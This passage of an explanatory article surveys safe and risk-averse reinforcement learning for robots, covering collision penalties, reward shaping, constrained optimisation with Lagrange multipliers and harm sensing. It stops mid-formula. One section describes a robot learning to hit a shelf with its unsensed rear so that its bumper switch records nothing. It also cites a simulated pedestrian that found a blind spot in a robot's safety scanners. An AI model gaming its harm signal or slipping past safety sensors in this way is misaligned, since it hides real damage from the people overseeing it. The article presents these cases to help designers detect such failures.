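# Risk-averse reinforcement learning in robots and learned avoidance of harm

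## How a robot learns from reward, and what makes it cautious

Risk-averse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training robots to give rare bad outcomes, such as collisions and falls, more weight than their probability alone would justify. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a machine improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that scored well. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the goal is the best average score, but a robot that achieves this may still run into something now and then. Researchers have tried several quite different ways of preventing that.

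Most robots that learn from reward start in a simulator. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers commonly transfer what is learned there to the physical machine, often using extra techniques to handle the differences between simulation and reality. Some groups train on the hardware itself, or let the robot keep adapting while it works. A well-designed reward can encourage safe behaviour, but standard reinforcement learning does not guarantee that the robot will respect any limit.

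### States, rewards and returns

The learner, whether a robot or a simulated one, goes by the name of *agent*. At each step it observes a *state* (its position and speed, say, and the readings of its range sensors) and takes an *action*. It then receives a *reward*, a single number that may be negative. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards in it:

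G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later rewards. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17, so the agent does slightly better by reaching it sooner. If episodes have a known maximum length, γ can be 1, and every reward counts in full. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest *expected* return, which is the average over all the ways an episode could turn out.

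To improve a policy the agent needs some forecast of where its actions lead. A *value function* supplies one: V(s) is a learned estimate of the return to expect from state s onwards. (A common variant, written Q, estimates the return to expect after a particular action in that state.) The agent corrects the estimate after each step by means of the *temporal-difference error*:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

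Here s is the state the agent has left, s′ is the state it has reached, and r is the reward for the step. If δ is positive, the step turned out better than forecast, and the algorithm raises V(s) by a fraction of δ. If δ is negative, the algorithm lowers V(s). Many algorithms also use δ to adjust the policy, making an action more probable when a positive δ follows it.

An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate would never find out whether some other action is better. Training therefore includes *exploration*, in which the agent deliberately tries actions that do not look best. In the simplest method, the agent takes a random action with a small fixed probability, such as 10%.

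### Two routes through a corridor

Suppose a wheeled robot has to reach a goal in a building. It receives a reward of +10 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each second that passes. A short route takes 10 seconds and has a 2% chance of a collision, while a long route takes 30 seconds and has no chance of one. An episode lasts at most 60 seconds, a collision does not end it, and rewards are not discounted.

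| Behaviour | Time | Chance of a collision | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 s | 2% | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Long route | 30 s | 0% | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Standing still | 60 s | 0% | −6 |

With five seconds left on the short route, the correct value is 9.5, and one second later it is 9.6. Early in training, the estimates might be 8 and 9 instead. After the robot drives for a second, the temporal-difference error is δ = −0.1 + 9 − 8 = 0.9. The estimate of 8 was therefore too low, and an algorithm that corrects by a tenth of the error raises it to 8.09. Once both estimates are right, δ = −0.1 + 9.6 − 9.5 = 0, so the algorithm leaves the estimate unchanged.

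This reward doesn't count collisions, so a robot that hits something on the short route drives on and still earns 9 points. Training on it produces a robot that takes the short route every time and gets the highest possible score. That robot collides on about 20 of every 1,000 trips and has a better than even chance of a collision within its first 35.

Counting the collision as a loss does not necessarily make the robot avoid the risk. At a loss of 50 points, a 2% chance takes one point off the average, so the short route still averages 8 points and the long route 7. Out of 100 trips on the short route, about 98 return 9 and two return −41, while the long route returns 7 every time. A learner that maximises the average is correct to pick the short route, because the 98 good trips outweigh the two terrible ones. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement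 Learning*, call this objective *risk-neutral* because it ignores how widely the returns spread around their average. They borrow a more extreme case from Heger, who studied worst-case learning in the 1990s. Leaving out a small term common to both, one policy averages 311 and another 310, but the first policy's worst possible return is 44 and the second's is 310. A risk-neutral learner would still choose the first because its average is one point higher.

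The robot with the lowest return in the table stands still for a minute and harms nobody. Its failure to do its task is a nuisance, whereas a *catastrophe* is an outcome that the designers treat as unacceptable. The return alone does not distinguish the two, so somebody has to decide which events count as catastrophes. Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues (2023) reviewed 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning in *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* and concluded that the dangers in a task are externally defined and to some extent subjective. For example, a bump against a shelf and a bump against a patient can produce the same sensor reading. The deciding factor is often whether the agent can recover. García and Fernández point out that a robot helicopter that has crashed cannot get back into the air on its own.

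### Chance and ignorance

The 2% on the short route is the same whether the robot has made ten trips or ten thousand. This uncertainty comes from randomness in the world. The technical term is *aleatoric* uncertainty, but this report calls it "chance". In reinforcement learning, according to *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026), it arises from random rewards, random transitions between states and randomness in the policy itself, and it would remain even with infinite data.

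Ignorance (*epistemic* uncertainty) is a lack of experience that more data would remove. After 20 trips along the short route, the robot has about a two-in-three chance of not having collided yet. If it hasn't, its data show no danger on that route, and only further trips can correct them. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) explains that theory guarantees data will remove ignorance only in the limit of infinite data, and only if the data cover the whole range of inputs and the model is flexible enough to fit them. Coverage is a particular problem for a robot because the data it lacks are mostly about states that would damage it.

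Villalobos-Arias and colleagues use a hole in the floor to distinguish danger due to ignorance from danger due to chance. In a world without randomness, an agent that has learned where the hole is can avoid it for good. But an agent that slips at random will still slip however much it practices.

The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what the robot measures. *JUCAL* (2026), a work on classification, notes that additional measurements can reduce supposedly irreducible uncertainty. If the corridor collisions happen when somebody opens a door, a sensor on the door would let the robot predict much of the 2% now attributed to chance.

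Risk from chance and risk from ignorance call for different remedies. A cautious robot can reduce its exposure to chance only by accepting a lower average reward, here by taking the long route. When the risk comes from ignorance, it can also collect data carefully and perhaps find that the unfamiliar route is harmless. If its learning method doesn't distinguish the two, the robot may avoid a safe passage forever, or take a dangerous one because 20 trips happened to go well.

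### Harm done while learning

A robot whose finished policy always takes the long route never collides, but learning that policy from experience involves collisions. The robot has one collision per 50 trips on the short route, so it needs about 500 trips and ten collisions to get even a rough idea of the rate. García and Fernández point out that an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable. They conclude that in high-risk environments an agent cannot avoid such states completely without outside knowledge.

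A classroom exercise shows that harm during training can differ greatly from harm afterwards. An agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 for a fall, and during training one step in ten is random. An algorithm called Q-learning values each action as though the best available action will follow it. With this algorithm, the agent learns the shortest path, along the cliff edge, and keeps falling because of its random steps. Another algorithm, Sarsa, values each action by what the agent actually does next, including random steps, so the agent learns a longer path away from the edge and scores better during training. Once the random steps stop, however, the path along the edge is safe and scores better because it is shorter.

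A fall in a simulator wastes a little computing time, but a fall on hardware can wreck the robot or do worse damage. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) state in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that a robot learning on hardware may perform poorly but must not behave unsafely. Their algorithm starts with a cautious policy obtained from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, it adds the harm so far in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of the harm still to come if the cautious policy took over after that action. If the total reaches a set budget, the cautious policy takes control immediately. The researchers used this method to train a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five repetitions, the car stayed within its harm limit throughout learning and ended with roughly twice the reward of its starting policy.

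This is good evidence that a robot does not have to crash to learn on hardware. It also supports García and Fernández's point about outside knowledge, since the accompanying proof assumes that the starting policy is already safe. The proof limits expected harm with high probability, which is a weaker guarantee than ruling out every collision.

### How the problem got its name

Mathematicians were writing about risk in sequential decisions by the early 1970s. In 2015, García and Fernández brought the scattered work together under the name *safe reinforcement learning*, which they defined to include harm "during the learning and/or deployment processes". They sorted the methods into two branches. One changes what the agent optimises, for example to its worst outcome or to its average return subject to limits. The other keeps the ordinary objective and changes how the agent explores, mostly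 by using knowledge from demonstrations or a teacher. For instance, the winning entry in the helicopter task of a 2009 competition started with neural networks copied from teachers that made no errors. García and Fernández acknowledge that the branches overlap, because an agent with a different objective will also explore differently.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed "safe exploration" among five research problems. Their running example is a fictional office-cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Common exploration methods don't make this distinction, because they pick actions at random or treat untried actions as promising. Engineers usually deal with this by hard-coding an override, such as a rule that makes a helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground.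 Amodei and colleagues accepted that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand. They doubted that anyone could list every possible failure for an agent that runs a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation.

A related problem on their list, *distributional shift*, arises when an agent faces conditions unlike those of its training. For example, harsh cleaning methods that suit a factory floor could do a lot of damage in an office. They proposed an experiment that involves both problems, using a set of test environments with conceptually different pitfalls, varied enough that an agent could not pass by memorising the catastrophes it had trained on.

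Accidents involving cleaning robots and autonomous helicopters also matter to researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as harmful and unexpected behaviour from a system built for another purpose, and they argued that researchers can study accidents productively without invoking superintelligent machines. They expected the problem to grow as agents acted with more autonomy in more complex surroundings, where a person may be unable to correct a mistake in time. A robot that must avoid a harmful event without ever experiencing it is a small, testable case of this problem.

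### Four places for caution

In the corridor example, a designer can intervene at four points. The most obvious is the reward. The designer can deduct points when the robot receives a *harm signal*, a sensor reading that the designer treats as evidence of actual or likely damage. Alternatively, the robot can learn a separate value for pain, a second forecast that covers only harm. This keeps the 9 points and the danger of a collision as two numbers instead of adding them together.

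A third option keeps the learner's goals unchanged and puts a danger predictor or a filter between the policy and the motors, to discourage or replace actions that look unsafe. Schoellig and colleagues demonstrate a filter on the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, with the cart confined to a fixed stretch of track. The filter changed the learner's pushes only when they might have moved the cart out of bounds, and then as little as possible. The cart stayed within the limits, and the learner reached high returns in fewer trials, presumably because it spent less time on attempts that were bound to fail.

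Finally, the designer can change the objective and have the robot maximise something other than its average return, such as the mean of its worst few per cent of returns. This can make the robot avoid collisions only if collisions lower its return, and under the corridor's original rewards they don't. Every trip along the short route returns 9, with or without a collision, so even the most risk-averse learner would prefer it to the long route, which returns 7.

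## Putting a price or a limit on harmful events

The most direct way to penalise collisions is to subtract a fixed number of points, C, from the reward for each one. In the corridor example, a trained robot that collides on 2% of its short trips then averages 9 − 0.02C on the short route and 7 on the long one. The two are equal at C = 100. With a smaller penalty, a learner that maximises its average return takes the short route every time, so a robot trained with a penalty of 99 collides as often as one trained with no penalty.

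The threshold of 100 follows from the other rewards. The long route takes an extra 20 seconds and prevents one collision in every 50 trips, so the robot spends 1,000 extra seconds for each collision it avoids. At 0.1 points per second, that is 100 points. A designer who sets C at 50 has decided, perhaps without realizing it, that a collision is no worse than 500 seconds of delay. If somebody later doubles the time penalty to make the robot faster, the threshold also doubles, and a collision penalty of 150 no longer keeps the robot on the long route.

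### Too low for the finished robot, too high for the beginner

A penalty above 100 is enough for a robot that can already drive. Suppose a beginner collides in half its attempts but still reaches the goal in the usual time. At C = 50, its expected score is 9 − 25 = −16 on the short route and, if it collides as often there, 7 − 25 = −18 on the long one, whereas it loses only 6 points by standing still.

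| Penalty C | Trained robot, short route | Trained robot, long route | Beginner, short route | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8.6 | 7 | −1 | −6 |
| 50 | 8 | 7 | −16 | −6 |
| 100 | 7 | 7 | −41 | −6 |
| 150 | 6 | 7 | −66 | −6 |

No single penalty C suits both robots. The beginner gains by trying only if C is below 30, while the trained robot takes the long route only if C is above 100. At C = 50, the trained robot still takes the short route. The beginner does better to stand still until its collision rate on the short route falls below 30%, but it gets no practice while standing still.

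*Trajectory First* (2025) deliberately reproduced this kind of freezing by sharply increasing the penalty for collisions in a simulated task where a robot had to press a button. An existing learning method then produced policies that never touched the button, with final returns near zero. The paper's own method began with a phase that led the robot to high-reward behaviours before the penalty could make it avoid the button. All the policies from this method pressed the button, although their returns also fell.

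One remedy is therefore a good starting policy. Another is to raise the penalty as the robot improves, which Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) suggest for cars in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*. In the corridor, C could start at 20 and rise to 150 once the robot collides on fewer than one trip in ten, because driving is then better than standing still even with a penalty of 150. Knox and colleagues insist that the final value is the real penalty and that the lower values are only temporary aids to learning. The designer has to monitor the collision rate during training and raise C as the rate falls.

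Some engineers penalise standing still instead. *X-NavDP* (2026), a training method for robot navigation, penalises collisions and, separately, moving less than 0.2 metres in six seconds, and it ends the episode after 12 seconds without movement. In the corridor, an extra penalty of more than 10 points for standing still would get the beginner moving at C = 50. But a robot sometimes ought to stand still, for instance while somebody crosses in front of it, and the penalty applies then too.

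### Hints that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers also add rewards purely to speed up learning, which is called *reward shaping*. A robot that gets nothing until it reaches the goal may wander for a long time, so the designer gives it a few points for moving in the right direction. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) gives a small example of how this can go wrong, in which a bicycle loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal, that step earns 2 points overall, while a step back still loses 1. The bicycle can then gain a point each time it goes forwards and back, and repeating this forever earns more than reaching the goal. Similarly, in a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in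 circles around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the *potential*, to every state s. When the robot moves from s to s′, it receives the ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that adding F leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. (If γ = 1, every episode must eventually end, and the final state needs a potential of zero.)

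The proof is short. Let Q(s, a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where E is the average over what might happen next and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + F + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

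This is the same equation for a task whose reward is r + F, so the best achievable return in the shaped task is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action available in state s, so the highest-ranked action stays the same.

If the potential in Klassen's bicycle example rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a step forwards earns −1 + 3 = 2 points and a step back earns −1 − 3 = −4. A circle made of one step forwards and one back therefore loses 2 points, the same as without shaping. The bonuses along any path add up to the difference in potential between its two ends, so the bicycle gains nothing by wandering.

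The same cancellation prevents a potential from discouraging collisions. Suppose the designer gives the state "touching a shelf" a potential of −100 and every other state a potential of zero. The robot loses 100 points when it hits the shelf and gets all 100 back when it drives on. A short trip returns 9 with or without a collision, so the robot keeps taking the short route. A harm penalty is meant to change the best policy, so the robot must never get the points back.

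The two kinds of reward therefore serve different purposes, but designers often mix them up. Knox and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and were confident that 13 of them contained shaping, such as rewards for staying in the centre of the lane or penalties for changing lanes. Of the 13, they studied eight in detail, and none of those separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed a guarantee like the one above. They object on practical grounds, since a car penalised for changing lanes is also penalised for moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically.

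### One-off, graded and episode-ending penalties

A one-off penalty applies only on contact, so a path that misses an obstacle by a millimetre incurs no more penalty than one that misses it by ten centimetres. If the reward function also penalizes time or distance, the best path runs right along the obstacle's surface.

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, tested collision penalties on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting two pillars. The pillars drifted slightly around fixed positions, and the policy never observed them, so it could learn about them only through its reward. With a collision penalty alone, the arm passed within 9.6 mm of the pillars. Hao then made the penalty 25 to 50 times larger, but a safety margin appeared in only one or two of ten training runs.

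A *graded* penalty worked much better. It starts 8 cm from the pillar and grows as the arm gets closer, in proportion to

((0.08 − clearance) / 0.08)²

with the clearance in metres. At 4 cm the arm pays a quarter of the full amount, and at the surface it pays all of it. Despite the name "potential field" in the title, this is an ordinary cost that the arm never gets back, so the theorem on shaping does not apply, and Hao intends it to change the best policy. The arm kept 47.9 mm away, and collisions during training stopped at least eight times sooner.

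The margin helped when Hao made the pillars' radius 25 mm larger than in training. More than 88% of attempts succeeded with the graded penalty, compared with fewer than 10% without it. This is mostly because the arm left a 47.9 mm gap with the penalty but only 9.6 mm without it, which was too little to absorb the extra 25 mm. The arm kept the distance it had learned rather than adapting to the thicker pillars, and its paths were about 19% longer. A graded penalty also applies to harmless proximity, so it could make a mobile robot avoid a doorway that it would pass through safely.

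Designers can combine graded and fixed penalties. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a wheeled robot whose penalty grows exponentially as it approaches an obstacle, with a fixed penalty added if it gets closer than a minimum distance.

A third option is to end the episode at the first collision, so that the robot loses any reward it would have earned afterwards. This deters collisions less than one might expect. A collision halfway along the short route lowers the return from 9 to −0.5, which is equivalent to a penalty of 9.5 points, and the short route still averages 8.81. Ending the episode also encourages early crashes, because the robot stops losing points for time. An untrained robot that drives into the nearest wall after one second returns −0.1, compared with −6 for standing still. The designer needs an explicit penalty of more than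 5.9 points to make an immediate crash worse than standing still.

Ending the episode also cuts short the robot's practice where it needs it most. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, compared the usual rule with one that allowed a second collision before the simulator reset the robot. Both versions gave 10 points for reaching the goal and deducted 10 for a collision. The learning update still treated each collision as an ending, so later rewards could not offset the penalty. In the final tests, any collision counted as a failure.

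After 50,000 training steps, the robots that had been allowed a second collision succeeded in 96% of tests in the training environment, compared with 93% for the others. In a new environment, the success rates were 80% and 74%. These figures are averages over ten training runs. The gains are modest, but they go against the intuition that stricter training rules produce safer robots.

A robot may learn to tolerate collisions if it can keep collecting rewards after them. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) reports on simulated robots that explored an area using cameras and could continue after a collision, with a severe penalty. The best policy explored 20.38 sectors on average. When the researchers changed the rule so that a collision stopped a robot permanently, the same policy, without retraining, explored only 11.48. A policy from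 another search method kept further away from objects and explored 13.61 sectors under the new rule. The first policy had evidently come to rely on being able to continue after a collision.

### Crash rates that published rewards accept

A reward function weighs collisions against everything else, so one can calculate how many collisions an agent maximizing it would accept. Knox and colleagues did this for autonomous driving. They compared three trips: one that reaches its destination, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. Nearly everybody would rank staying parked above a trip that is certain to end in a crash. Nine of the published reward functions came with enough detail to calculate the returns, and seven of them gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

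For a finer measure, they looked for the success probability p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

They then converted p into a distance. A car that succeeds with probability p completes p/(1 − p) full trips for every crash, plus the half trip that ends in the crash. The distance driven per collision is therefore

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

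For example, with p = 0.9 and trips of 10 km, the car drives 95 km per collision. A longer distance means a stricter reward function.

Knox and colleagues estimated the distance per collision for various groups of American drivers, including 16- and 17-year-olds who are over the legal alcohol limit. Under even the strictest of the nine reward functions, a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as their estimate for the drunk teenagers would still be acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The human figures are also rough, because they rest on collisions reported to the police, and the figure for drunk teenagers comes from multiplying the teenagers' risk by 37. But the gap is so large that the comparison would hold even if those figures were far off.

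The same test applies to the corridor, where a successful trip returns 9, a trip with a collision returns 9 − C, and standing still returns −6. Driving therefore has a higher expected return than standing still as long as the chance of a collision is below 15/C, which is 30% at C = 50. A designer who would rather leave the robot parked than have it collide more than once in 1,000 trips needs a penalty of 15,000.

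The robot's actual collision rate can differ from the rate calculated this way. At C = 150, driving with collisions on 10% of trips earns at least as much reward as standing still, yet a trained robot takes the long route and never collides. The calculation matters most when no safe alternative exists or the robot has not learned one. It also requires no training. All eight research groups that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had instead tuned their rewards by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Such tuning can miss a reward function that penalises collisions too lightly, because the car may drive acceptably only with that learning algorithm and amount of training.

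A penalty of 15,000 would stop almost any beginner from driving. Knox and colleagues accept that a car may correctly learn that it isn't yet good enough to drive, and then never start. They argue that the reward should still describe what people want, and that better starting policies and temporary reward shaping should deal with the difficulty of learning.

### Paying for the reading instead of the damage

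In practice, the collision penalty depends on a sensor reading, which may not match the actual collisions. *X-NavDP* penalizes the robot when the contact force exceeds 6.5 newtons or rises by more than 2 newtons. This rule sensibly ignores light touches, but it also wouldn't penalize a robot that leaned on somebody with a force that grew slowly to 6 newtons.

Suppose that the corridor robot has a pressure switch on its front bumper and nothing at the back, and that the designer penalises each press of the switch by 150 points. If the robot drives down the short route normally, it averages 6 points. If it takes the corner in a way that swings its rear into the shelf on 2% of trips but never touches anything with its front, it scores 9 every time. The long route scores 7. During training, some of the robot's random variations produce this swing, and because those trips score better, the algorithm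 makes them more frequent. The robot ends up taking the short route and still hitting the shelf, but the switch records no collisions. This can happen without the robot representing the sensor or intending to deceive anybody.

In the nearest documented case, the learner was a simulated pedestrian rather than the robot. In *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) looked for flaws in a factory transport robot's collision avoidance by training a virtual pedestrian in a simulator and rewarding it for colliding with the moving robot. Ceiling cameras sent the pedestrian's position to the robot's controller, and laser scanners triggered an emergency stop if anything entered the zones they covered. The pedestrian learned to cause a collision by walking into a gap between two of those zones, where the scanners did not detect it.

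The study shows that ordinary trial and error can find a blind spot in a real safety design without any information about where it is, although the robot was not the learner and had no penalty to avoid. A robot that loses points only when its scanner reacts has a similar incentive to end up in the blind spot. Designers can reduce the problem by training in a simulator, where they can read every contact from the physics calculation, even where the robot has no sensor. On a physical robot, they need an independent check for damage, such as an outside camera or an inspection.

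### Setting a limit instead of a price

All of these penalties require the designer to say what a collision is worth. It may be easier to say how many are acceptable. A *constrained Markov decision process* is a description of a task (its states, actions, probabilities and rewards) with one or more limits added. The robot has to

maximise J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

where J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected amount of harm in an episode, and d is the limit.

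Suppose the corridor has its original rewards, no collision penalty and a limit of one collision per hundred trips (d = 0.01). A robot that takes the short route on a fraction q of its trips averages 7 + 2q points and 0.02q collisions per trip, so the limit allows q to be at most 0.5. The best policy therefore chooses each route with probability 0.5 and averages 8 points per trip.

The usual way of solving such problems brings the price back but lets the algorithm find it. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard version. It combines the return and the limit in one expression, the *Lagrangian*:

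L = J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The number λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. The robot learns to make L as large as possible, which amounts to ordinary training with a penalty of λ per collision. Meanwhile the algorithm adjusts λ after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is a step size. λ rises when the robot causes more harm than the limit allows and falls when it causes less, though never below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation".

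With η = 1,000 and the multiplier λ starting at zero, the trained corridor robot begins on the short route. Its collision rate exceeds the limit by 0.01, so each round adds 10 to λ. Once λ passes 100, the long route becomes the better choice and the robot switches to it. The collision rate drops to 0.01 below the limit, so the next round subtracts 10. From then on, λ stays near 100 and the robot spends about half its rounds on each route. With smaller steps, the swings shrink and λ settles at 100, the same threshold as before, without the designer having to calculate it.

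A fixed penalty cannot reliably produce this result. With a penalty below 100, the robot causes 20 collisions per 1,000 trips, and above 100 it causes none. At exactly 100 the two routes tie, so nothing steers the robot towards an even split. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a stronger result for a simple problem that doesn't allow mixing. They minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below a limit. If the penalty per unit of sin x is less than 1, the best choice raises sin x to its maximum, whatever the limit, and if it is more than 1, the best choice reduces sin x to zero, leaving the allowance unused. No fixed penalty gives the right answer, even one equal to the correct Lagrange multiplier. An adjustable multiplier found the right answer at every limit they tested, provided they damped its swings enough.

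Designers can also keep a fixed penalty but apply it only to harm above the limit. In the corridor, a penalty of ρ × (J_C − 0.01) above the limit yields exactly the even split for any ρ greater than 100. Consistent with this, *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) reports that one such penalty method is equivalent to the constrained problem once the factor exceeds the largest multiplier. However, the designer doesn't know the largest multiplier beforehand, and too large a factor can make learning unstable.

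Squaring the excess makes the penalty smoother, but the policy never quite meets the limit. With ρ = 50,000, the corridor robot still collides on 1.1% of its trips. *CSPO* (2026) explains that smooth penalties usually become exact only as the factor grows to infinity, and that the large factors needed in practice can make behaviour overly conservative.

### What designers gain over hand-tuning

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a limit is better than a fixed penalty whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. A limit is stated in units people understand, such as collisions per hundred trips, and anybody can check whether the robot meets it. Loosening a limit is a visible decision, whereas lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning. A limit also carries over between tasks more easily. If the short route became safer, with a collision on 0.5% of trips, the robot could use it every time under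 the 1% limit. With a penalty of 500, which might have seemed suitably strict before, the robot would still take the long route.

Tuning a penalty by hand can also take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a neural network that must have at least half of its connections removed. A systematic search for the right penalty took seven complete runs, while a constrained method can meet the target in one. Their evidence comes from problems such as classification, where the model's behavior doesn't affect the data. A robot's policy determines what data it collects, which makes it harder to coordinate updates to the multiplier and the policy.

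Spoor and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots, with 2,480 training runs over eight tasks. In four tasks a robot navigated around hazards, and in the other four a legged or crawling machine moved as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit. For each task they tried 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to find the best one for a given limit. They then compared that best multiplier with the update rule above and with a more elaborate rule.

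The best fixed multiplier varied from task to task, and the researchers found no general rule for predicting it. Even the best one found could land far from the limit. In a task with a limit of 25 units of harm, it produced 4.75, which was far more cautious than the limit required. The automatic rules often did as well as the best fixed multiplier without needing 25 trial settings, but none of the three approaches was consistently best. The best choice sometimes changed when only the limit changed. Results also varied a lot between runs, so a method that met the limit on average could still exceed it in individual runs.

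This supports a narrower case for constraints than Ramirez and colleagues make. Adjusting the multiplier automatically avoids most of the search for a penalty weight, but it doesn't reliably produce a safer or more capable robot than a well-chosen penalty does.

### Why the multiplier swings

Much of the trouble comes from delay, because the multiplier responds to harm that has already happened and the policy needs time to respond to the multiplier. The beginner from the earlier table, for example, collides in half its attempts at the corridor. With a limit of 0.01 and η = 1,000, this exceeds the limit by 0.49, so a single round raises λ from 0 to 490. Standing still is now by far the best option, and the robot freezes, as it would under a fixed penalty of 490. Here, though, λ falls by 10 per round while the robot stands still, and after about 46 rounds it reaches 30 and driving becomes worthwhile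 again. If the robot hasn't improved by then, the cycle repeats.

A smaller step size makes the swings gentler, but it also lets the robot break the limit for longer before the multiplier λ rises enough to stop it. Solving for the best λ directly makes it jump between its lowest and highest permitted values as the harm crosses the limit, even with perfect measurements. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this happens because the expression is linear in λ for a fixed policy. The paper adds a term that makes the transition smooth.

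Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, used a method from control engineering. The ordinary update accumulates past violations, so it keeps penalizing the agent after the violations stop. They added two terms, one responding to the current violation and the other to how fast the harm is changing, so the multiplier can react before the limit is broken. In their experiments this reduced the swings and set a new record on a standard set of safety tasks. Spoor and colleagues later tested the common version without the rate-of-change term, and it did not consistently beat the ordinary update.

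Tuning is harder with several limits. *LOCU* (2026) tested the remedy of Stooke and colleagues with multiple constraints and found that only a narrow range of settings kept the robot reasonably steady near its limits. Other researchers use a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state, so that it can be high beside a shelf and low in open space. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that these networks also oscillate and can wrongly assign high multipliers to the safe area around a hazard. To address this, the researchers add a squared penalty that acts immediately while the multiplier is still adjusting.

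### What a limit on the average permits

The corridor robot can avoid collisions, but under a limit of one per hundred trips it still has one per hundred, because using the whole allowance saves time. This is reasonable for bumps against a shelf, but setting such a limit on catastrophes means that the designer has approved a certain number of them in advance.

The limit applies to the finished policy and not to the robot's behaviour while it learns. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) notes that the multiplier's current value may produce an unsafe policy at any point in training, so the method may be unsuitable if safety matters during learning. In *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a four-legged walking robot trained with a constrained method gradually tilted less but still broke its limits while exploring. Spoor and colleagues say that Lagrangian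 methods are "not strict constraint enforcers by design", and they ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need.

An average can also hide very bad episodes. In *Saute RL* (2022), a simulated car trained with a Lagrangian method caused an average of 16.65 units of harm per episode, but at least 51 in the worst tenth of episodes and at least 64 in the worst hundredth. This policy would have met a limit of 20 on average harm. One response is to limit or penalise the average harm over the worst few per cent of episodes, known as conditional value at risk (CVaR), as Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues (2025) do in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control*. A later section explains how this works.

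Setting the limit to zero to rule out harm disables the part of the method that corrects for excessive caution. The multiplier falls only when expected harm is below the limit, and expected harm can't be below zero. Every collision in training therefore raises the multiplier permanently, including those from the robot's first attempts. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) tried a limit of zero on tasks for which earlier studies had allowed 25 units of harm. Training became unstable, and the Lagrangian methods never reached a reasonable reward.

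## Experiments on punishing a robot and on letting it sense damage

A penalty for harm needs a sensor reading to trigger it. The designer can also give that reading to the policy as an input, alongside position and speed, without imposing a penalty. Three researchers in Germany and Sweden compared the two uses on a simulated robot arm. They reported that the input helped, while the penalty slowed learning and increased harm during it. If this were true in general, it would be evidence against penalizing harm, the most direct way to make robots cautious.

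### Turning damage into a number

The cheapest harm signal comes from joint angles, which most robot arms measure anyway. Every joint has mechanical stops, and software can convert closeness to a stop into a number. Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017), in *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, did this for the arm of a Nao, a small humanoid robot. They call the result *nociception*, the sensing of actual or potential damage, and distinguish it from pain, which is an experience. Their signal is zero over the middle 80% of a joint's range. In the outer 10% at either end it is

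n = exp(−½(d/m)²)

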